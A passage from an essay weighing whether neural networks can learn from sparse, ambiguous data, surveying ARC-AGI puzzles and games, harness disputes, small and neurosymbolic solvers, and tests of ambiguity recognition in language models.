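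The part of CL-bench closest to the critics' argument requires models to discover a pattern in data or work out how a simulated environment behaves. The models did worst on these tasks, solving about 12% on average, and GPT-5.1 solved 18%. Their results also varied more from run to run. This is some evidence that models find it harder to discover a rule than to follow one, but the passages in this part were also the longest, and scores fell as prompts grew longer. The main results include no human score, so they don't measure how far behind people the models were.

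Many models now accept prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, but Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, caution that they may not use such long texts well. Some earlier models could not reliably find a single sentence planted in a long text.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

A model can also learn new material through fine-tuning, which stores it in the weights. The model can draw different conclusions from the same facts depending on whether it learned them through fine-tuning or read them in the prompt. For example, a model fine-tuned on the sentence "Anna's teacher is Boris" may be able to name Anna's teacher but not say whom Boris teaches. It can easily say whom Boris teaches when the sentence is in the prompt.

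In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues compared learning from the prompt with fine-tuning, using invented facts so that pretraining could not help. Models generally drew several kinds of inference more flexibly when the information was in the prompt than when they were fine-tuned on it. But fine-tuned models could sometimes reverse a relation when it belonged to a larger body of connected facts. Fine-tuning also worked better when the researchers had a model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt and added them to the training data.

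This helps explain why the same model can seem both quick and slow to learn. A good explanation in the prompt may achieve more than fine-tuning on much more material, but the effect ends when the explanation is no longer in the prompt.

Written notes can preserve what a model learns from its prompt. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (Zhao, Fountas and Wang, 2026) describes a system that turned 72 chess lessons into a textbook, tested a model with fixed weights on it, and rewrote the chapters that had led to wrong answers. When the model could look up relevant chapters, it played against the same model without the book and came out of the opening with the better position in 69% of games.

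### Does this count as learning from sparse data?

Brown and colleagues set out the central dispute in 2020. GPT-3 needed fewer examples to do a new task than earlier models, which brought it closer to people, but it had trained on about 300 billion tokens, or 1,500 times Patel's figure for a person. They could not say how often GPT-3 learned a new task from the prompt and how often it recognized one from its training. They suspected that this varied by task. GPT-3 probably learned invented words from the prompt, but it must have learned to translate during pretraining.

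If the question is how much data a network needs to learn a task from scratch, the count should include the trillions of examples it saw before the three in the prompt. But Brown and colleagues remark that it isn't clear what people learn from scratch either. If the question is whether a network can learn a new task after long training, the relevant issue is whether that training has to include the task itself.

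The controlled experiments show that it does not. In the study by Raventós and colleagues, practice on tens of thousands of tasks prepared a network for an unlimited number of others. Learning from examples doesn't always require trillions of tokens either, as TabPFN and the small word-learning networks of Wang and colleagues show, but each of these networks can do only one kind of task. Training on trillions of tokens seems to add breadth, so that one model can learn from examples about law, chess or grammar.

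The experiments do not establish how far a network can go beyond the kinds of task it has practised. Lake and Baroni's meta-learning networks handled new words but not longer sequences of actions. Researchers can identify such limits in a small network because they wrote all its exercises. Nobody can list the kinds of task in a large language model's training text, so the most direct test is to give it problems designed to be unfamiliar and written after its training ended.

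## The ARC-AGI tests of unfamiliar puzzles and games

The best-known problems of this kind come from the AI researcher François Chollet. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or giving it more practice. A program that has played millions of games of Go may beat every human player and still be unable to learn a simple card game. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills. By this measure, if two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new task, the one that needed less experience is more intelligent.

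Testing this requires tasks that neither people nor machines have practised and that need little prior knowledge. Chollet's first collection of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, relies on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from early childhood. According to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), core knowledge includes basic geometry and the idea that objects hold together and persist.

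### A small grid puzzle

Each puzzle shows a few input grids and their correct outputs. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The grids have up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. The invented puzzle below is much smaller. Its letters stand for red, blue, green and yellow squares, and its dots stand for empty cells.

```
Example 1             Example 2             Test
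R . .     . . .       . . .     . . .       G . .     ? ? ?
. . .  →  . . .       . B .  →  . . .       Y . .  →  ? ? ?
. . .     R . .       . . .     . B .       . . .     ? ? ?
```

Example 1 fits both "turn the grid upside down" and "every square falls to the bottom". Example 2 rules out turning the grid upside down, since that would have left the blue square where it was. In the test, two squares share a column, which happened in neither example. If the squares are solid, yellow lands on the bottom row and green lands on top of it. But the examples also fit a rule that keeps only the lowest square in each column.

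Most people would probably stack the squares, because they expect objects to be solid and to keep existing. So a puzzle like this tests whether the solver has a suitable prior and can infer a rule. Random guessing would almost never work, because ten colours allow a billion 3 × 3 grids.

### Scores on the static puzzles

Language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, according to a passage by Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. o3 was one of the first reasoning models, which are language models trained with reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC-AGI-1's public practice puzzles, but the test puzzles were private.

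ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its puzzles take more steps or combine several rules, and people need about five minutes for each instead of 30 seconds. The best commercial model scored 37.6% that December (ARC Prize, 2025). ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 91% to 96% for the leading models of October and November 2026, all of which reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

ARC Prize doubts that these scores reflect only learning on the spot. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could get round the test. A model writes millions of similar puzzles and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. The private puzzles would still be new to the model, but most would resemble something it had practised.

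The paper's evidence that something like this has happened comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or any colours, but in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours that ARC puzzles use for those numbers. The model must have trained on a lot of ARC material, though this doesn't show how many of its correct answers depended on that training. Pretraining on such material is probably not enough for a high score, because models that answer without written reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

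### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 short games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. In one game, players have to work out that they are in a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level of each game is easy, and in later levels the player has to combine what they have learned.

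ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 provide fixed examples, while in the games the player has to act to get evidence. The player can therefore resolve an ambiguity by testing it. If a key might either move a shape or rotate it, pressing the key once shows which it does.

ARC Prize took several precautions to keep the games unfamiliar:

- The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". Clues of this kind had helped people greatly in the platform game that Dubey and colleagues altered.
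- The designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions put together.
- Beyond the opening level, random play should win a level less than once in 10,000 attempts.
- Only 25 games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 private games to test commercial models and another 55 for competitions. The private games are harder and have mostly different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should help less than it did with ARC-AGI-2.

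### Scoring against people

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a player needs on first meeting a game. Each completed level gets the score

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the median number of actions that people needed and a is the number the model needed. If the median is 10, a model that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 would score 1%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the median. The score for a level cannot exceed 115%.

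Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the last counts six times as much as the first. A model that completed only the first three, taking twice the median number of actions on each, would score 25% × (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or about 7%. The final score is the average over all games, and a model has to complete every level to reach 100%.

ARC Prize got its human figures by paying members of the public to play in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that 486 people tried 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 people. About ten people tried each game, with only one attempt each. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

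This is all ARC Prize means when it calls the games 100% solvable by humans. Most individual attempts failed, even on the easier public games, where people finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%). ARC Prize also calculates the median for each level only from players who completed it, which raises the standard on hard levels. A score of 100% is therefore much better than a typical person's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

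In April 2026, ARC Prize began comparing models with the median player on each level instead of the second-best. Under the old rule, one player's lucky early choice could set an unreasonable standard. ARC Prize also raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%, because under the lower cap a player who did badly on one level could not make up for it on others. It estimates that the changes affected scores by about half a percentage point, so they explain almost none of the later rise.

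### From below 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading commercial model, at 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, a record at the time, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

Later scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can run during a test. ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. For the newest models, the Standard scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December.

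| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
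| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's list of results includes only the higher score for each of the last four models, without the harness used. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 must come from the Provider Adapter, since Faisal gives 81.2% as the model's Standard score.

A high score on the static puzzles did not guarantee a high score on the games. GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly mastered ARC-AGI-2 when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In November, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. These gaps fit ARC Prize's suspicion that practice on similar puzzles had raised ARC-AGI-2 scores, but they could also arise because the games, unlike the puzzles, require exploration and a long memory.

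With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra beat the human median on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after models learned to finish the games, because it thought the models would need much more exploration.

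Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make next. In a game with coloured parts that change length, one plan began "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where 8 and 10 are colours. Such notes are hard to explain as trial and error. They look like a description of the rules that the model then used for planning.

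### The dispute over memory

The harness that ARC Prize used in July discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its recent moves and the brief notes attached to them, but it had to work out again what its plan had been. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness discarded the oldest part as well. One picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 40 pictures, and some games run to hundreds.

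Low scores under these conditions are hard to interpret. ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%, and attributed their failures to systematic reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, OpenAI examined runs by the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and traced much of its confusion to the harness. The company then changed two settings to keep the model's reasoning between moves and to summarise old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

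Chollet accepted settings of this kind. In a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he allowed general-purpose settings available to all of a company's customers, if testers report the settings and the cost. He ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He also acknowledged that using different settings for different companies' models makes the models harder to compare.

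Purpose-built harnesses can contain much of the human problem-solving that the test is meant to measure, which is a good reason to exclude them. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but stayed at 0% on another. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a harness that had models write each game's rules as a program.

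The Provider Adapter contains no such strategies, yet GPT-6 Astra scored much higher with it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". With the Standard harness, it scored 62.7% at maximum effort. Constantin also objects to the widely quoted comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses.

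That objection is correct, but the article's title goes too far, because most of the improvement came with the new model in both setups. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. When both models could keep their reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol got 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra got 99.9% on the harder private ones.

The Provider Adapter also seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human testers could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. The Standard harness also tests whether a model can decide what is worth writing down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, which the best models can't yet fully do. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. Both scores are above OpenAI's estimate for the average person, although that estimate is for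 the public games.

### What the games say about premise 2

In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 was some of the best evidence for premise 2, that neural networks alone cannot learn and reason robustly from sparse, ambiguous data. By September, it had become strong evidence against any version of the premise that applies to learning new tasks after long training. GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar rules and goals in fewer actions than the median successful player, and ARC Prize did not give it a tool for running code in those tests. Whether this counts as learning "robustly" depends on how far the ability extends beyond such games.

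OpenAI may have trained its model on similar games. More than five months passed between the release of the public games and that of GPT-6, which gave developers time to generate many such games and train on them, though ARC Prize has not reported that OpenAI did so. Even with this training, Astra would still have had to learn each private game's rules during play, because the private games have mostly different mechanics. Such training would be a large-scale version of Lake and Baroni's meta-learning, and it might also fail on a different kind of exercise.

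A few results from other games suggest a wider ability. OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ends. But this was a single run, with no human scores for comparison. The game is also a sequel, so the training data could have included much advice about the original.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues more generally that reasoning models can automate tasks only in fields where they already have enough knowledge and where a program can check exactly whether an answer is right. Human reasoning, it says, does not depend on knowledge of the field in this way. Astra's success casts doubt on the first condition, because the games were designed to require almost no knowledge. It does not challenge the second, because a game always registers when the player has completed a level.

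The games' fixed rules also make ambiguity easier to resolve than it often is in the real world. A player who is unsure what a key does can press it again and often undo the result, but a doctor whose patient's symptoms fit two diseases may have no further test to order. Players of ARC-AGI-3 are rewarded for resolving ambiguity by experiment, but they get no credit for recognising that the evidence will not settle a question.

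Astra also cost more per game than people did. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. The score counts only moves in the game, so a model can do any amount of calculation between moves without lowering its score. More reasoning did not always cost more, since with the Provider Adapter, Astra's run at maximum effort was cheaper than its run with effort set to "none".

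The high cost may not last. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard in nine hours, using an open model on a single graphics card. Cost is therefore a reasonable objection to calling Astra as efficient as a person today, but it is weak evidence of a lasting limit.

### How long each test lasted

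The history of the three tests also bears on premise 3, the claim that more data, larger networks or further training cannot make up for the weakness. ARC-AGI-1 was released in 2019, and it took five years for a model to score above 80%. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 in June 2026, 15 months after the test's release. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 just over five months after that test's release.

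This pattern would be surprising if networks were levelling off well short of people. Critics can reply that networks did well on each test only after its format had become familiar, and that developers had more reason to prepare for ARC-AGI-3 than for an obscure set of puzzles in 2019. A high score on a new kind of test in its first weeks would best answer them, but no network achieved one on any of the three versions.

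When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. It is now developing ARC-AGI-4, which it aims to release in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. The new test will be about invention, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

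## Whether networks succeed alone or with symbolic tools

Premise 2 concerns neural networks alone, but many of the systems that do well on ARC puzzles have other parts. Some write and run computer programs, and others search through many candidate rules. In *Breaking news*, Marcus criticises the kinds of network that have dominated for three decades and says AGI needs approaches that generalise better beyond their data. He has long proposed combining networks with programs that manipulate symbols. If he is right, symbolic parts that developers have added, such as running code and systematic search, should account for much of the steep rise in scores since 2024.

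In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) describe symbolic AI as AI in which people write the facts, skills and rules of thumb as code. They consider it rigorous but inflexible, and neural networks flexible but not rigorous. A neurosymbolic system combines the two.

An answer to an ARC puzzle counts only if every cell is right, and a grid can have 900 cells. A network that had worked out the rule but made a random error on one cell in a thousand would fill in a 900-cell grid correctly only about 41% of the time (0.999⁹⁰⁰), while a correct program would do so every time.

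The usual reply is that in most of these systems the network writes the program. Deciding which program to write after seeing three examples requires reasoning from sparse data, while running it is routine. Programming languages have also changed little since GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1, but the networks that write the programs have improved greatly. Comparing systems with different parts on the same puzzles can help settle how much each part contributes.

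### Small networks that write no programs

The smallest network to do reasonably well is CompressARC, which has 76,000 weights. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the network starts from random weights for every puzzle and trains only on that puzzle, which typically has three examples. It applies the bias towards simplicity directly, by looking for the shortest description of the puzzle. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one graphics card, and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

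Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with a network of 7 million weights. It reaches an answer by repeated revision:

1. It starts with the puzzle, a first guess at the answer and a set of numbers that serves as a scratchpad.
2. It updates the scratchpad several times, using the puzzle and the current answer.
3. It uses the scratchpad to revise the answer.
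4. It repeats the updating and revising up to 16 times.

The network needed a lot of training on few puzzles. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, puts this training at about 750,000 updates with 768 examples each, or 576 million examples, counting repeats and altered copies. The competition's time limit allowed only about 15,000 smaller updates, so McGovern started with a network already trained on public puzzles and scored 6.67%.

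The blogger mvakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, objects that the figure of 7 million weights is misleading because the Tiny Recursive Model also learns a separate code for each puzzle, and these codes add more than 100 million weights. mvakde got almost the same results, 44% and 7%, from an ordinary eight-layer transformer without repeated revision. Training it from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles and altered copies of them took an hour and a half on one graphics card. Removing the puzzle codes lowered the ARC-AGI-1 score to 24%. So did giving the network each cell's place in a single line instead of its position in three dimensions. As in the experiments with planets, the way the network received its data mattered a great deal.

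Training on many puzzles together helped too. When mvakde trained the transformer on each puzzle separately, it scored 20%, the same as CompressARC. People also draw on experience with other problems, but they can solve a new puzzle without seeing the rest of the test.

It is less clear how much repeated refinement helps. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* examined a forerunner of the Tiny Recursive Model that scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1. The forerunner's unusual two-level structure made little difference compared with a transformer of similar size, but repeated refinement, especially during training, helped substantially. However, mvakde's network reached a similar level without repeated refinement.

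Some networks do much of their learning after they receive the test. *arc tiny transformer models* describes a network with 50 million weights that solved 9% of ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles after training from scratch. The score rose to 47.75% when its developers trained it further on the examples in the test puzzles, had it answer 128 altered versions of each puzzle, and submitted the two best candidates. The further training, called test-time training, changes the weights to suit new puzzles, but no separate program applies a rule.

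More training has raised scores on the harder puzzles. Trelis' *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training* reports about 15% on ARC-AGI-2, up from about 8%, after doubling the number of passes through the data and adding generated examples. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists a larger related model at 16.0%. Faisal reports the best result for a small network, 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard, using 76 million weights trained from scratch. That is well above the 2025 winning score. It would be weaker evidence of learning from little data if the network had been trained on millions of generated puzzles.

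Two people who tried ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, so small networks remain far behind people. But these networks can infer some unfamiliar rules from about three examples without running code or training on trillions of tokens.

### A solver with no network

Case and Danger built AlexNot to see how far a program could get without any neural network. It keeps a collection of candidate rules, alters the promising ones, and selects for those that give the shortest overall description of the examples. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on core knowledge such as movement and counting, guide the search.

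AlexNot solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles. Each took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035. NVARC, the winner of the 2025 competition, scored 24.03% on the private puzzles and cost $0.20 per puzzle. According to NVIDIA, NVARC was based on a network with 4 billion weights. Its developers had trained it on generated puzzles, and it was trained further on each test puzzle's examples.

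Case and Danger then combined the two solvers and scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. Although the scores come from different sets of puzzles, this is good evidence that a symbolic solver can find answers that a network misses, and it supports the kind of design Marcus favours. But AlexNot, like the program that learned handwritten characters from one drawing, is efficient partly because people wrote some of its knowledge by hand. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

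### How a coding agent solves a puzzle

In 2026 the winning score on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles rose from 24.03% to 91.25%. Yi-Chia Chen's winning system ran offline, as EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports. Four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the Grand Prize. In January, Chollet and colleagues had predicted that reaching this accuracy would mainly take engineering, while matching human efficiency would take new ideas.

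Frieder describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It uses an open language model with 176 billion weights, compressed to run on four graphics cards. The earlier puzzle in which coloured squares fall to the bottom of the grid can illustrate how the entry works:

1. Several copies of the model study the examples separately, and each proposes a program. One copy might write a program that turns the grid upside down.
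2. The copy runs its program on the examples. The program moves the red square in Example 1 to the right place, but leaves the blue square in Example 2 in the middle row, when it should be at the bottom.
3. The copy revises the program so that every square drops to the bottom of its column. This version gets both examples right.
4. A further stage, the refiner, inspects the solutions from all the copies and revises the answers before submitting them.

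Two squares share a column in the test grid, and running the code cannot determine how to handle them. A program that stacks them and a program that keeps only the lower one both pass every check, so the model has to choose based on its priors.

As this puzzle shows, running code discards rules that contradict the examples, as the idealised learner did in the calculation of how many examples are enough. The network proposes the rules and chooses among those that remain. In Bayesian terms, the network supplies most of the prior, and the code checks the fit.

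Frieder's entry for the ARC-AGI-3 games works in a similar way, except that the model must collect its own evidence. It tests an idea about the rules with a few moves, then saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code in files, which it can consult after the earlier moves no longer fit in its prompt. Its weights are not updated on the test games. Frieder attributes the entry's success to many complementary choices in design and training rather than to one decisive component.

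The table compares these systems. Their scores come from a mix of public and private puzzles, so small differences mean little. Dashes mark missing figures.

| System | Parts | Weights | Training material | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | Network | 76,000 | The puzzle itself | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Network | 7 million, plus puzzle codes | Public puzzles and altered copies | 45% | 8% |
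| mvakde's transformer | Network | – | About 1,000 puzzles and altered copies | 44% | 7% |
| Small network reported by Faisal | Network | 76 million | – | – | 35.69% |
| AlexNot | Symbolic search | None | None; people wrote its knowledge | – | 13.33% |
| NVARC | Network with test-time training | 4 billion | Pretraining and generated puzzles | – | 24.03% |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Network and symbolic search | 4 billion | As for NVARC | – | 31.53% |
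| Frieder's entry | Network that writes and runs code | 176 billion | Large-scale pretraining | – | 87.22% |

The last row is weaker support for Marcus than it looks, because Frieder's model is also newer than NVARC's and 44 times as large. To separate the effects of the code and the network, one has to change them one at a time.

### How much the code contributes

Symbolica (2026) tested three commercial models on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, with and without the software it develops for coding agents. Without the software, the models could only reason in text.

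| Model | Reasoning in text | Running code | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | 49.58% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.81% | 70.27% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | 85.28% | 30% |

Replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 raised the text-only score by 51 points, more than twice what running code added for any model. Part of that rise may come from Opus 4.6's larger reasoning allowance. Running code added fewer points as the models improved, but it still removed between a quarter and a third of the failures each time.

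Scores also depend on the network when the method is fixed. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a method that generates programs, tests them and improves the best ones over many rounds. The method doubled or tripled the scores of cheap models, but it reached only 34% with open models, compared with 95% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) compared agents that kept notes in words with agents that wrote their understanding of a game as a program. Every version scored higher with a stronger model.

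When the network is weak, search can contribute most of the successes. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a language model wrote candidate programs in a small special-purpose language, and a symbolic search then altered and recombined them without using the model again. The model's own programs solved 2 of 60 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and the search solved 4 more.

The biggest gain from code came in the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with a harness designed by Zeng and colleagues, compared with 38.3% when it could only keep its reasoning between moves, though games with low scores got a second attempt at a higher effort setting. With the harness, the model first decided which parts of the picture were objects and which of their properties to track. Then it wrote a program that modeled how each action changed those objects, tested the program against everything it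 had seen, and used it to plan.

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, added a step in which the agent rewrites its program in a simpler form. If two programs fit the same record of moves, the simpler one is more likely to remain accurate on the next level. A person built this bias towards simplicity into the procedure, but the network still has to find the simpler program.

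GPT-5.6 Sol finished nearly all the games when it wrote the rules as a program, but failed most of them when it didn't. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra got a nearly perfect score on the harder private games by keeping its rules and plans in notes, without running code. So the next generation of models largely overcame the need for an executable program on these games.

Hand-designed symbolic components have not always helped, either. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's milestone award in June with an open 27-billion-parameter model that explores the games by writing and running Python. The team found that the model performed worse with specially made tools than when it improvised. The team credited its progress to better base models and to showing the model pictures of the board. The second- and third-place entries chose their moves directly, without writing code.

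### What "alone" can mean

These results bear on premise 2 differently depending on what the network did for itself and what other software did for it.

The clearest case of a network working alone is one that uses no outside tools, whether it answers at once or writes out its reasoning first. Success on unfamiliar problems in this setting would directly refute premise 2. The small networks' results refute the extreme claim that networks cannot infer a new rule from a few examples, but 44% on ARC-AGI-1 is too low to count as robust. Opus 4.6's 79% on ARC-AGI-2 without code is high enough to seriously challenge the premise, but the puzzles are public, their answers are online, and the model may have been trained on many similar ones.

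Chollet and colleagues suggest that written reasoning can be seen as a program in ordinary language. On one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. A network that reasons at such length generates, evaluates and carries out its own ideas, though a critic might call this process of trying and rejecting ideas a symbolic search. If that search counted as outside help, no network that writes out its reasoning would count as working alone.

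A network that writes explicit rules in its own notes is also working alone in any ordinary sense. The surrounding software only stores the notes, as paper would for a person, and the network interprets and applies them. GPT-6 Astra's results in this setting refute premise 2 for one important ability, learning the rules of unfamiliar games after long training. The notes do consist of symbols, as Marcus could point out, but that would mean a network had learned to create and use symbols without the separate symbolic program his proposal calls for.

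A network that runs code gets real help, because an interpreter applies its rules without mistakes. If the network succeeds this way, premise 2 can still stand, but only as a claim about what networks can do alone. It then gives much weaker support to the conclusion about AGI, because the interpreter is a general-purpose tool that computers have had for decades, and a developer can attach the same one to any network. Marcus could fairly call the result a hybrid, but building it would require no new scientific idea.

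In a designed hybrid, such as AlexNot with NVARC, people supply rules or a search method suited to a particular kind of problem. Marcus would expect such a hybrid to succeed, and its success is compatible with premise 2. That success would be strong evidence for the premise if networks without such parts stopped improving well below the hybrid's level. But Opus 4.6 had already scored 79% on ARC-AGI-2 by reasoning in text when Case and Danger reported 31.53% for AlexNot and NVARC together.

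## Tests with ambiguous or incomplete evidence

Running code can eliminate a rule that contradicts the evidence, but it cannot choose between two rules that both fit. Suppose a lamp won't light and there are four equally likely explanations: a dead bulb, a broken switch on the lamp, a faulty wall socket or a power cut. A good reasoner considers all four, assigns each a probability and looks for the test that best distinguishes them. If no test is possible, the reasoner should answer that the cause is unknown.

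The value of a test can be measured in bits. *Question Asking as Program Generation* (2017) models the questions people ask in the game Battleship. It defines a question's expected information gain as how much the answer reduces uncertainty, averaged over the possible answers. Four equally likely explanations represent log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty.

- Plugging a second lamp into the same socket splits the explanations two and two. If it lights, the fault is in the first lamp's bulb or switch; if not, it is in the socket or the power supply. Either way 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the test yields 1 bit.
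- Changing the bulb splits them one and three. There is a 1/4 chance that the lamp lights and nothing remains uncertain, and a 3/4 chance that three explanations remain, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. The average remaining uncertainty is about 1.19 bits, so the test yields about 0.81.

The best test can depend on how likely each cause is. If the bulb is the cause 70% of the time and each of the other causes has a 10% chance, changing the bulb yields about 0.88 bits of information, while the second lamp yields only 0.72.

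### Noticing a second meaning

"I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can mean that the speaker is worried about the cat or is sorry to report the accident. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a test called AmbiEnt from 1,645 pairs of sentences, about a third of them ambiguous. They asked models to reword ambiguous sentences once for each meaning. Judges accepted 32% of GPT-4's answers, compared with about 90% of the rewordings that came with the test. Linguistics students and the researchers wrote those rewordings, so the 90% doesn't measure how well ordinary people would do the task. Ordinary people could recognise the meanings, though, as on average 93.7% of the judges accepted every correct reading of a sentence.

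Newer models identify ambiguities well when told what to look for. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) tested models on management tasks that each contained three planted ambiguities. The models were given a list of possible types and told to name exactly three. Of the types named, 88% were correct for GPT-5.1 and 92% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

Noticing an ambiguity without a hint is harder to measure, because a model may notice it and answer anyway. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised roughly 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. But the models almost always answered when given the question itself, and none asked for clarification in more than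 about 5% of cases.

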